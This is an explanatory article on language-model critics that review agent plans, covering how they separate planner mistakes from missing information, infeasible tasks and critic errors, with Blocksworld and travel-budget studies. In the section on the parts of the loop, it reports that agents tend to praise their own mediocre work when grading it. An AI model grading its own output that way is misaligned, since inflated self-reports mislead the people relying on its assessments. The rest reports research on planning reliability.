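# Language-model critics in agent planning, and how they tell planner errors from missing information

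## What is a critic loop, and what can make a plan fail?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web search or a booking system, to carry out tasks. A task with several steps needs a plan, and language models often get plans wrong at the first attempt. Many developers therefore have a model review the plan before the agent acts on it. The model that writes the plan is called the planner, and the model that reviews it is called the critic. In a critic loop, the planner writes a new plan in response to the critic's objections, and this repeats until the critic approves the plan or the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

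Sending a plan back to the planner makes sense when the planner made a mistake. But a plan can also fail because the planner wasn't given a fact it needed, the task has no solution, or the critic misjudged a good plan, and in those cases another draft is at best wasted effort.

### The parts of the loop

Some planners write the whole plan before the agent does anything, while others plan as they go. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) describes feedback-based planning, in which the agent drafts an initial plan, calls a tool, adds the result to what it already has, and revises the plan before the next call. The agent may revise the plan because of an execution result, such as an error from the booking site, or because of an assessment of the plan. A critic supplies these assessments, which can arrive before the agent has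 spent any money.

A constraint is a condition that the plan must meet. Many constraints, such as a budget, come from the user. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a travel-planning system from Google Cloud, describes two other sources. Search results may show that a hotel requires a minimum stay, and common sense supplies constraints that nobody writes down, such as that a holiday normally ends in the traveller's home city. These unwritten constraints are easy to miss. In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, left out lunch after a 9 a.m. arrival and proposed a restaurant in the wrong city.

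The context is everything a model can see when it plans or judges: the task, the rules, the search results, earlier plans and earlier feedback. Even when one model plays both roles, the planner and critic have separate contexts, which may differ, sometimes by design. For example, the AI company Anthropic offers an agent platform with a separate grader that cannot see the writer's reasoning, according to the company's *Outcomes*. A 2026 Anthropic engineering post gives a reason for separating the roles: agents tend to praise their own work when grading it, even when a human can see that it is mediocre. A separate evaluator is still lenient towards machine-written work, but its developer found it much easier to tune towards scepticism than the model that wrote the work.

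The verdict is the critic's decision on the plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes about the simplest critic possible, which takes the history of the run and a proposed action and returns a written critique with a verdict of approve or reject. Choi and colleagues use three verdicts: valid, invalid, and "unsat", meaning no valid plan is possible with the information at hand. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* lists "satisfied", "needs revision" and a failure result for grading criteria that do not fit the work, plus results for a run that hits its cap or that the user interrupts. None of these results covers a missing fact, so a grader that lacks a price, for example, will presumably report that the work needs revision.

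Feedback is the critic's text on what is wrong with the plan. It can be as short as "over budget", but a detailed message such as "the hotel comes to $500 for two nights and the budget leaves $400" gives the planner much more information.

### From draft to approval

The critic loop grew out of two papers from 2023. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. This raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks ranging from dialogue to code. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents attempt the same task several times. After a failed attempt, a model writes down a lesson, which is added to the context of the next attempt. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied several critics to plans. They argued that language models could not verify plans themselves,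 and left correctness to sound verifiers, which are programs that never accept a plan that is invalid under a formal description of the task. The strong form of that position no longer stands, since Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got large gains on planning puzzles by using the model as its own critic.

Madaan and colleagues wrote the loop as three calls to a model M. Here x is the task, y a draft, f the feedback on it, t the number of the round, and p the instructions for each role:

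```
plan:     y[0]   = M(p_plan, x)
review:   f[t]   = M(p_review, x, y[t])
revise:   y[t+1] = M(p_revise, x, y[0], f[0], ..., y[t], f[t])
```

The reviewing call gets only the latest draft. The revising call gets every earlier draft and its feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. Specific feedback matters more on some tasks than others. When the researchers replaced it with generic remarks, ChatGPT's score at rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no feedback it fell to zero. On speeding up code, the score fell only from 27.5 to 26.0 with generic remarks and to 24.8 with no feedback.

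For plans, the review can be quite mechanical. In one puzzle that Bohnet and colleagues used, a hand must move blocks from one arrangement to another. Their critic goes through the plan action by action, checks whether each action's preconditions hold (the hand cannot pick up a block that has another on top), and works out the state that follows. If it finds a fault, the plan and the critique both go into the next planning prompt.

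The loop stops when the critic approves the plan or when it reaches a cap on the number of rounds. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds, and Anthropic's platform defaults to three and permits up to twenty. Bohnet and colleagues' algorithm returns the latest plan when it reaches the cap, so a plan from a critic loop may not have passed review.

If x contains the search results along with the task, the loop in those three lines uses the same results in every round. Extra rounds produce more drafts and more criticism, but no new facts about the world.

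### A trip on a $700 budget

Suppose a user wants to take a two-night trip for at most $700. The cheapest flight costs $300, which leaves $400 for the hotel, or at most $200 a night. Here are four ways a plan for this trip can fail.

In case A, the agent's search returned two hotels, at $250 and $280 a night, but missed a cheaper one. With these results, the cheapest plan any planner could make costs $300 + 2 × $250 = $800.

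In case B, the search also returned a hotel at $190. A valid plan costs $300 + 2 × $190 = $680, but the planner still chose the $250 hotel.

In case C the search returned the hotels at $250 and $280, exactly as in case A, and no cheaper hotel exists anywhere.

In case D the planner found the $680 plan. The critic never saw the prices, and it rejects the plan as over budget.

| Case | Nightly prices the planner had | Does a valid plan exist? | Plan submitted | Cause of failure | Repair |
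|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $250, $280 | Yes, outside the context | $800 | Missing information | Search again, or ask the user |
| B | $190, $250, $280 | Yes, within the context | $800 | Planner error | Revise the plan |
| C | $250, $280 | No | $800 | Infeasible task | Refuse, with the reason |
| D | $190, $250, $280 | Yes, and the planner found it | $680 | Critic error | Fix the critic |

Critic loops suit case B best. It is a planner error, meaning that the context allowed a valid plan and the planner did not produce one. Here, the planner overlooked a fact it needed that was in the context. The repair is to revise the plan, and feedback that names the cheaper hotel should be enough. Other planner errors involve no overlooked fact, such as picking the $190 hotel but booking it for the wrong nights. Giving a model the right facts does not prevent planner errors. To separate reasoning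 from retrieval, Shinn and colleagues gave a model the correct supporting text for a set of Wikipedia questions, and it still got 39% of them wrong. Current models are far stronger, but overlooked facts are still common enough for recent work to list them as a separate type of failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Context Miss", where the agent overlooks relevant information it already has, from "Insufficient Context", where essential information is absent.

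Case A is a failure from missing information, which means that the context allowed no valid plan, or gave no way to recognise one, but further facts would have. Recognition would be the problem if, for example, the search also returned a third hotel with no price. A plan with that hotel might cost $680 or $1,100, and neither planner nor critic could tell which. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise version of the idea for question answering, defining a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. An agent can apply this test in the middle of a task because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Insufficient context does not guarantee failure, since the strongest models in the study still answered correctly in 35–62% of such cases, by drawing on what they had learned in training or by guessing well.

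The repair in case A is to search again or ask the user. Choi and colleagues describe a trip for which no accommodation in the chosen cities both offered a private room and accepted children under ten, so their system proposed searching in a different city. The agent may be at fault for the gap in case A, since it ran the first search, but a new draft from the same two hotels will still cost at least $800.

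Bi and colleagues define their category more narrowly. Their check for insufficient context starts when an agent claims at some step that something is missing, and a language model then judges whether it really is missing. An agent that submits the $800 plan without making such a claim doesn't trigger the check.

A task is infeasible, as in case C, when no valid plan exists whatever information the agent gathers. The agent should refuse and explain why, ideally naming the constraint that rules out a plan. Only the user can decide whether to stay one night instead of two, which would cost $550, or raise the budget to $800, which would cover both nights. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat recognizing infeasible tasks as part of planning. They built 400 test cases in which refusal is the correct answer by introducing contradictory constraints, removing information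 or tools, or making visual evidence inaccessible. The label "unsolvable" therefore covers cases like A as well as cases like C. That is reasonable for a test in which the model gets one chance to answer and cannot look anything up. An agent with a search tool needs to distinguish them, because refusing in case A would give up a trip that was available for $680.

The critic can also make mistakes. In Case D, it raises a false alarm by rejecting a valid plan. The opposite mistake is a false pass, where the critic approves an invalid plan. This can happen even when no facts are missing. For example, in early runs, the evaluator that Anthropic describes identified real faults in the work and then approved it anyway.

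How to fix a critic depends on why it erred. The critic in case D lacked the prices, so it needs access to them. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) includes a prompt for this situation, which tells the critic to check the work against the live state of the app, using read-only tools, before it gives a verdict. If the critic had the prices but added them up wrongly, more access wouldn't help, but a few lines of code could do the sum. Kambhampati and colleagues turned the budget limit in a travel-planning test into an automated critic of this kind. If nobody fixes the critic, the loop treats case D like case B and sends a sound plan back to the planner for revision.

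### Two cases that look identical

In cases A and C, the models see the same task, the same flight and the same two hotels. If the critic shares those search results, it can correctly report in both cases that the plan is $100 over budget and that no combination of the available options would fit. It has no basis for telling the two cases apart, because a model's output depends on its context, its training and some randomness in the choice of words, and none of these differs between A and C. A model may have learned in training that most towns have a room for under $200, which could make another search worth trying, but this would apply equally to both cases.

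In Case B, by contrast, the evidence of the mistake is inside the loop. Any critic with the search results can find the $190 hotel and do the addition.

Choi and colleagues stay within this limit because their "unsat" verdict refers only to the options found so far, which is also how they define an unsatisfiable problem in the formal terms of constraint satisfaction. Their system responds as it would in case A, by searching again, for up to ten steps in their main experiments. If it finds the $190 hotel, the question is settled. If it finds nothing, case C becomes more likely, but how much more depends on the search tool. When the tool reads from a list of every hotel in town, one thorough query is proof. On the open web, ten empty searches are only evidence, and at some point the agent has to refuse or ask the user without knowing which case it was in.

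## How does a critic review a plan against constraints and earlier feedback?

Some constraints apply to a whole plan. To check a budget, a critic adds up the prices and compares the total with the limit. Other constraints depend on the order of events. A traveller can only fly out of a city they have already reached, so the critic has to work out where they will be before each flight. Keeping track is harder in long plans, because a mistake about the situation after step 3 can make every later check unreliable.

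### Checking a plan action by action

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built their critic around this bookkeeping. Their planning prompt contains a definition of the puzzle, solved examples (usually sixteen), the problem to solve, and an instruction to give the plan without commentary. The definition is in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. It lists each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects. For example, picking up a block requires that the hand is empty and that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards, the hand holds the block.

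The critique prompt contains the same definition, the problem and the proposed plan. The critic must write out the state after each action, check the next action against it, and finish with "the plan is correct", "the plan is wrong" or "goal not reached". Unlike Choi and colleagues' "unsat", none of these verdicts means that the information is insufficient. The puzzles don't need such a verdict, because the prompt contains every relevant fact.

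In outline, with M as the model, the algorithm is:

```
record = empty
for step = 0 to k:
    plan     = M(planning prompt, problem, record)
    critique = vote over N runs of M(critique prompt, problem, plan)
    if critique approves the plan: stop
    record   = record + plan + critique
return plan
```

The researchers set k to 10. The loop also ends early if the record makes the prompt too long, which happened with a puzzle about a robot moving between rooms but not with the blocks puzzle. As in Madaan and colleagues' loop, only the planner gets the record. This keeps earlier verdicts from affecting the critic's judgment, but it also means the critic can't detect when a mistake has come back.

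The vote is optional. In the main version, the model reviews the same plan five times and the majority verdict wins. A tie counts as "wrong", so with two reviews both must approve. This rule makes the critic stricter, which is useful because the critic passed bad plans much more often than it rejected good ones. Over ten rounds, voting five times raises the maximum number of model calls from 20 to 60, although the reviews can run in parallel. The averages were lower, at about 6 calls per problem without voting and 14 with five votes, because many loops stopped early.

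Most runs used no sample reviews, but for some the critique prompt also included eight. The researchers wrote one by hand, used the model to generate others, and made sure that the verdicts agreed with VAL, a standard program for validating PDDL plans. In those runs, they used a sound verifier to prepare the critic but not in the loop itself.

### One puzzle, four plans

Bohnet and colleagues print a full run on a puzzle from Blocksworld, the block-moving domain. At the start, blocks b4, b1, b2 and b5 form a stack, from bottom to top, and b3 stands alone on the table. The goal is to have b3 on b2, b2 on b5, and b1 on b4. The planner's first plan has twelve actions, and the critic gets through eight of them:

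| Step | Action | Do the preconditions hold? | Stacks afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift b5 off b2 | Yes | b4-b1-b2, b3 (hand holds b5) |
| 2 | Put b5 on the table | Yes | b4-b1-b2, b3, b5 |
| 3 | Lift b2 off b1 | Yes | b4-b1, b3, b5 (hand holds b2) |
| 4 | Put b2 on the table | Yes | b4-b1, b2, b3, b5 |
| 5 | Pick up b3 | Yes | b4-b1, b2, b5 (hand holds b3) |
| 6 | Stack b3 on b2 | Yes | b4-b1, b2-b3, b5 |
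| 7 | Pick up b5 | Yes | b4-b1, b2-b3 (hand holds b5) |
| 8 | Stack b5 on b3 | Yes | b4-b1, b2-b3-b5 |
| 9 | Pick up b2 | No, b3 is on top of it | None |

A critic can correctly reject a plan and still make errors in its feedback. Here, only one of the critic's two reasons is correct. The other is that b2 is not on the table, but the critic's own notes after step 4 place it there.

The planner's second plan keeps all twelve actions and adds two after step 8, to lift b3 off b2 and put b3 on the table. Lifting b3 is also impossible, because b5 is now on top of it. The problem began at step 6, when b3 was put on b2 before b2 had been put on b5. The check finds the first action that the hand can't carry out, which may come well after the choice that caused the problem.

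The third plan puts b2 straight onto b5 at step 4 and then b3 onto b2. This completes the puzzle in six actions, but the planner adds two more: pick up b1 from the table and stack it on b4. The critic rejects the plan at step 7 because b1 is already on b4, where it has been from the start. The first two plans contained the same mistake in their last two actions, but the critic stopped before reaching it. Stopping is partly justified, since an impossible action leaves no state against which to check the next one. But nothing in the first plan moved b1 before step 11, so a critic that kept checking could have reported this fault two rounds earlier.

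Deleting the two extra actions would have been enough. The planner instead lifts b1 off b4 and puts it back, and the critic approves the new plan. (The paper prints the first plan again above this last critique, apparently by mistake, but the critique lists the eight actions it checks.) The approval is correct because a valid plan only has to be executable and reach the goal. A user who cared about wasted moves would need a critic that checked for them.

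### A bank of critics

A trip involves many kinds of rules, and one reviewer may not be the best judge of all of them. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and a bank of critics reviews them. Hard critics check the constraints that determine whether a plan is correct, such as timing and resources. They can be programs like VAL, simulators or unit tests. Soft critics judge style and how well the plan fits the user's preferences. The researchers allowed language models to be soft critics but not hard ones. The system may return a plan once all the hard critics accept it.

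Each critic may need the plan in a different format, so a language model translates it. If the translation is wrong, even a sound critic can give a wrong verdict. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using more critics to check the translation's syntax, but a translation with perfect syntax could still name the wrong hotel. The guarantee also covers only the rules that somebody has encoded. If the user wants a quiet room and no critic checks for noise, a plan with a room above a nightclub can pass.

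A controller collects the critics' objections and writes the planner's next prompt. It can pass them on in turn, have a language model summarise them, or steer the planner towards a different sort of plan. Without a controller, the planner might receive feedback from a hard critic that calls for a cheaper hotel and feedback from a soft critic that calls for a nicer one, with no indication of which to prioritise.

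Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, built a version for 180 travel requests. The prompt supplied all the flights, hotels and restaurants, so the agent had nothing to look up. A format critic ran first, because the other critics couldn't parse a malformed plan. Critics for common sense and for hard constraints followed, and the controller joined their feedback together. The critics that flagged problems most often checked the budget, the accommodation, and whether the plan's details matched the data. These problems aren't independent, since changing the hotel also changes the total cost. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, all the critics together produced nine correct plans. The common-sense critics alone produced five, the hard-constraint critics three and the format critic two. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with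 the critics catching different faults.

A later paper, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), shows a merged complaint in full. GPT-4o mini plans a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. The controller sends back the request, the data, the rejected plan and two numbered complaints: the stay breaks the room's minimum-nights rule, and the breakfast on day 3 is invalid or missing from the data. The complaints don't give the minimum stay or name a suitable room, so the planner has to find both in the data.

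### How much to tell the planner

Kambhampati and colleagues describe four levels of feedback. Suppose the planner that chose the $250 hotel when one at $190 was available also booked the wrong nights. The critic could reply "no, try again". It could report the first error it found, that the plan is $100 over budget. It could report all the errors, adding that the nights are wrong. Or it could suggest a repair, such as booking the $190 hotel for the correct nights.

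A critic that suggests repairs has to do some of the planning itself. Kambhampati and colleagues propose building such critics from partial planners, which are programs that solve part of the problem or a simplified version of it. A recent agent study, *From Uncertainty to Action*, uses a language model instead. Its critic adds a corrected next action to the critique, or abstains if it finds nothing wrong. This saves the planner a search, but it gives up one advantage of critics, since spotting a fault may be easier than finding a good plan. In the Blocksworld run, checking the stack was enough to see that b2 was covered, but repairing the plan meant going back to step 6.

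Gundawar and colleagues compared three of the levels with GPT-4o mini on calendar scheduling, where the model had to find a meeting time that suited everyone. A bare rejection consistently did worse than a full list of errors, but reporting only the first error did about as well as the full list. That is encouraging for critics that stop at the first error, though calendar scheduling is an easy case for them. A single clash is enough reason to choose a new time, and the new time replaces the whole answer, so details of a second clash may not help much. Fuller feedback may help more in a long plan, where the planner can keep most of the old actions and repair only the one the critic identified, as it did in the second Blocksworld plan.

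### What earlier feedback adds, and how it misleads

A record of failures is meant to keep the planner from repeating them. In the calendar task, Gundawar and colleagues ran the loop for up to 50 rounds and varied how many rejected answers the planner could see. Accuracy rose as the planner saw more of them, but only marginally beyond about ten. Adding the critiques of those old answers made no significant difference. This makes sense because each answer is just a time slot, so knowing that Tuesday at 10 failed is almost as useful as knowing who was busy. Removing duplicates from the list of failures consistently made the planner do worse, which is harder to explain.

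Earlier feedback can also change the data that the planner sees. Suppose the planner picks a studio with a seven-night minimum for a five-day trip. No revision of the plan can make that studio work, so Gundawar and colleagues deleted such rooms from the data once a critic had rejected them. With this filter, GPT-4o's success rate on travel plans rose from 21% to 36%, while GPT-4o mini's barely improved, from 12.2% to 12.7%. The filter suits their loop because the critics are programs that check a room against fixed rules. With a less reliable critic, the filter could make a solvable task unsolvable, for example by deleting the $190 hotel after the critic wrongly rejected it.

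Failed attempts left in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when a critic has judged every one of them correctly. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. Although the models were told to check each solution before writing their own, accuracy fell by around 10–20% for most of the open-weight models (those that anyone can download). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were tested only on maths, lost less accuracy. With one wrong solution in the prompt, GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any test and Gemini 3 Pro about four.

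Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tests when the researchers stated explicitly that the draft was incorrect and warned against copying its answer. They could measure the draft's influence directly on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, because each answer has a tree structure. The new answers were closer in structure to the wrong draft than answers written without it. When the models recognised the mistake themselves, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much worse than with a clean start. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined over repeated rounds of revision, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts improved it.

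This need not contradict the calendar result, where more failures in the prompt helped, because the two studies made different comparisons. Gundawar and colleagues compared a long record with a short one inside the same loop, on a task with few possible answers. Cheng and colleagues compared having a record with having none, on problems hard enough that strong open models sometimes failed them. Their error signal also amounted to "no, try again" and didn't show where the mistake was. A critique that identifies the faulty step might counteract the pull toward earlier attempts, but the Blocksworld run gives some reason for doubt. The planner had a detailed critique of its first plan, yet it repeated all twelve actions in the same order, including the one that caused the trouble, and inserted two new ones.

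Both results suggest that the planner should keep the lesson of a failure but see less of the failed draft. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote or filtered the wrong drafts before the next attempt, the models did better, but not as well as with a clean start. The controller in LLM-Modulo can also ask for a plan unlike the earlier ones.

### When the agent repeats a failed action

A critic that reads the history of a run has to decide whether an earlier failure counts against a new proposal. Suppose an agent tries to switch off a server, gets an error, and proposes the same action again. A corrected version may be fine if the first attempt failed because of a typing mistake, but if it failed because the server was still carrying traffic, trying again is pointless until the traffic has moved.

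*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* gives its critic rules for reviewing repeated actions. The critic's prompt distinguishes a syntax error, such as an unexpected argument, from a domain error, such as a failed precondition. If the agent repeats an action after correcting its syntax, the critic "MUST APPROVE" it. The critic may reject a repeated action only if the earlier failure was a domain error.

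These instructions stop the critic from treating every repetition as a mistake, but an action with correct syntax can still be impossible. An agent could misspell the shutdown command, fix the spelling and try to switch off a busy server, and the prompt would require the critic to approve the action. The rule on domain errors can also be wrong after conditions change. Once the agent has moved the traffic, switching off the server is correct, even if the same action failed earlier. Bohnet and colleagues' method avoids both problems by checking whether the action's preconditions hold now.

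The study covers 50 tasks in five domains: Blocksworld, a robot carrying balls between rooms, parcel delivery, balancing traffic across servers, and assigning hospital beds. Ten of the tasks have no solution. The models read each task in ordinary language, while VAL checks every action against a PDDL version that the models don't see. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They chose models without built-in extended reasoning because the methods under test were designed for such models. All four are much weaker than current models.

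The study tested the model offline, where it wrote a complete plan from a full description, and online, where it used tools to inspect the situation and act, one call at a time. A badly formed call returned an error and changed nothing, but an action with an unmet precondition ended the run. The online agent had no inherent disadvantage, because it could gather the full description in four calls, plan just as it would offline, and carry out the plan within its call limit.

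Even so, every model did worse online. GPT-4o had the best results in both settings, with 77.5% of solvable tasks offline, when prompted to think step by step, and 40% online. Only 7% of the agents' actions followed a fresh check of the current state.

For the online tests, the baseline was ReAct, a common agent design in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning before each tool call. The critic version added a review by the same model before every action and before the final submission. Pooled over the four models, the results were:

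| | ReAct | ReAct with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks completed | 37 of 160 | 31 of 160 |
| Solvable runs ended by an unmet precondition | 67% | 66% |
| Solvable runs that used up their calls | 0.6% | 15% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Average tokens per run | 25,600 | 45,100 |

The critic did not raise the success rate of any model. It hardly changed the number of impossible actions, which a critic should catch, so it did not solve the problem of unmet preconditions. Timeouts increased because each rejected proposal used up a call. None of the differences in success was statistically significant, and with only 40 solvable tasks, each run once, the study can't show that the critic made agents worse.

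The researchers point to the information available to the critic. It read the same history as the agent and had no tools of its own, so it had to reconstruct the current state if the agent had not looked it up. The prompt also asked only whether the move was safe and valid, without the action-by-action procedure that Bohnet and colleagues used. The instruction about domain errors was of little use, because a real precondition failure ended the run and so never appeared in the history the critic read. The only domain errors there would be those the critic had alleged when rejecting earlier proposals. The critic could then use one mistaken rejection as grounds for another, although the study doesn't test whether this happened.

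The offline half included a narrower critic, which could report only faults such as unknown names, wrong arguments and bad formatting. It never improved on plain prompting by more than five points. Such faults were rare, with 1.3% of outputs for solvable tasks malformed across all the offline methods. By contrast, 46% to 64% of plans, depending on the method, contained an action with an unmet precondition.

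The models were consistently poor at recognising unsolvable tasks. Across both halves of the study, they identified them in 32 of 360 runs, although the prompts explained how to declare a task unsolvable. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs.

The researchers recommend that a sound validator check each action before the agent carries it out. An impossible action would then produce an error message instead of ending the run. They leave open whether the agents would make good use of the message.

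## Does criticism improve plans when all the information is supplied?

A Blocksworld prompt contains every relevant fact, so if the puzzle has a solution, any failure must come from the planner or the critic. Researchers can separate the two by replacing the language-model critic with a sound verifier such as VAL. If a loop solves 90% of the puzzles with VAL and 80% with the language model, the critic's mistakes account for about ten points. The planner accounts for the other ten, because it failed to solve those puzzles within the allowed rounds even with perfect verdicts.

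### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4, then a leading model, on 100 Blocksworld puzzles. It solved 40 at the first attempt, 55 when it critiqued its own plans for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when the plan validator VAL critiqued them instead. GPT-4 could fix most of its mistakes when the verdicts were reliable, so its self-criticism was the weaker part of the loop.

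The critic approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but it also approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Of the 92 plans it approved, 41% were invalid.

The false-pass rate of 84% makes the critic look worse than it was on a typical plan, because it counts only final plans. The critic had approved nearly all of those, and the bad plans it caught in earlier rounds are left out. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, also measured GPT-4's verdicts on 500 Blocksworld plans, and it passed 64 of the 345 invalid ones, or 19%.

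Even a 19% false-approval rate is a serious problem in a loop, because a planner that keeps failing gives the critic many bad plans to judge. If the critic's errors were independent, it would approve at least one of 15 bad plans with probability 1 − 0.81¹⁵, or about 96%. The errors probably aren't independent, since one model is reading a series of similar plans. Extra rounds still increase the chance that the critic approves a bad plan, even though they also give the planner more chances to succeed.

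Stechly and colleagues tried the loop on three more tasks. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Mystery Blocksworld is the usual puzzle with unrelated words in place of the names of actions and facts. The third was the Game of 24. Each test had 100 problems, so the scores below are also percentages:

| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 as its own critic | Sound verifier that reports the first error | 15 fresh attempts, checked by the verifier | Valid answers GPT-4 rejected as critic |
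|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 97% |

The paper reports that self-critique made results worse in almost every domain. Only the fall in graph colouring is large enough to be convincing, since the other two declines amount to two and four problems. The later paper grew out of the group's workshop papers, so its Blocksworld gain probably comes from the same runs as the 2023 result and shouldn't count as a replication.

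Performance on graph colouring collapsed because the critic rejected correct answers. When its verdicts were tested separately, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings, and its critiques often cited links that weren't in the network. A loop with a critic like this discards correct answers, runs out of rounds and returns a later attempt that may be worse.

The researchers also tested whether the feedback itself helped. They asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, with no feedback or memory of earlier attempts, and had the sound verifier pick out a correct answer if there was one. This did as well as the loop with feedback on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. On the Game of 24, it caught up when allowed 25 attempts, solving 42 problems.

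They concluded that the level of detail in the feedback made very little difference, but their own Blocksworld scores don't fit that conclusion. GPT-4 solved 60 puzzles with a verifier that reported only that the plan was wrong, and 87 with one that named the first error. Given 25 fresh attempts at each puzzle, it solved 72. Naming the faulty action lets the planner keep the rest of the plan, whereas learning that an arithmetic expression equals 12 instead of 24 doesn't help it much in finding a new one.

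### A critic nearly as good as a verifier

Bohnet and colleagues got much better results from self-critique with Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a version from October 2024. On puzzles with three to five blocks, the model's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it reviewed its own plans and took a majority vote over five reviews. With a sound verifier as the critic, it reached 91.5%. The other tests in the table used a single review and no sample reviews in the critique prompt:

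| Test | Planner alone | Own critic | Sound verifier | Share of the verifier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

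The last column divides the improvement from the model's own critic by the improvement from the verifier. On the ordinary logistics problems, which involve delivering packages by truck and plane, a perfect critic would have added less than two points. The critic did worse on the hard sets, but the planner was the bigger obstacle there. Even with a sound verifier, the planner failed on 61% of the hard logistics problems.

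Some of the gain may come from reasoning in general rather than from criticism. The planning prompt ruled out commentary, so the critique was the model's first chance to work through the puzzle in writing. Slight evidence for this comes from a further test on nine small domains, with 21 problems each and one solved example in the planning prompt. On the satellite domain, the critic loop raised the score from 4.7% to 91.4%. Bohnet and colleagues also quote an earlier study in which the planner reasoned step by step before answering. It scored 50% on the satellite domain without a critic, and 95% on a ferry domain where the critic loop reached only 62%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different setups, but it suggests that a weak baseline made the critic look more useful in some domains.

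### Which instructions made the difference

Bohnet and colleagues used a newer model than the GPT-4 experiments had, wrote the puzzles in PDDL instead of English, put sixteen solved examples in the planning prompt instead of one, and told the model in the critique prompt exactly how to check a plan. They isolated the effect of the critique instructions by removing parts of them and rerunning the loop on 1,000 puzzles with three to seven blocks. The first plans were right about 56% of the time in every run.

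| Critique prompt | Final score | Model calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt with eight sample reviews, five votes | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Full prompt, no sample reviews, one vote | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the rules of the puzzle | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three-step instruction | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5% | 3.4 |

Removing the three-step instruction, which explains how to check each action, lowered the score by ten points. The shortest prompt still asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason in steps, but with it the loop raised the score only slightly, and the gain was within the margin of error.

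The critic seems to have gone wrong by approving many bad plans almost immediately. Every puzzle needs at least two calls, one for the plan and one for the review, so an average of 3.4 calls means that the typical loop ended in the first or second round, even though 44% of the first plans were wrong.

Leaving out the rules lowered the score by only about five points. Blocksworld is a standard puzzle, so the model had probably learned the rules in training. A critic for an unfamiliar booking system couldn't rely on having learned the rules that way.

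Bohnet and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the critique templates that Stechly and colleagues had used. With the puzzles in English, self-critique raised the score from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the puzzles in PDDL, it raised the scores from 40.3% to 47.3% and from 39.2% to 65.0%, respectively. The newer model therefore gained little from self-critique with the old prompts when the puzzles were in English and the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. Most of the disagreement between the studies seems to come from how the researchers posed the puzzles and asked for the review.

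The improvement also depends on the model. With the full prompt but no sample reviews or votes, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% on the three-to-five-block puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model, showed no improvement on Blocksworld.

False passes remained the main error even with the best prompts. They are also more harmful than false alarms in this loop, because a false pass ends the run with a bad plan, whereas after a false alarm the planner can still write another valid one. Requiring two reviews to both approve a plan brought the score to 84.5%, practically the same as a majority vote over five reviews.

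### What a perfect critic can't fix

Planning holidays and scheduling meetings are closer to what people want from an agent, and programs can check plans against the rules here too. Gundawar and colleagues tested their LLM-Modulo system on four such tasks, with all the necessary data in the prompt and up to ten rounds. They used the benchmarks' own scoring code as critics, so the loop could not return a plan that broke a rule the code checked.

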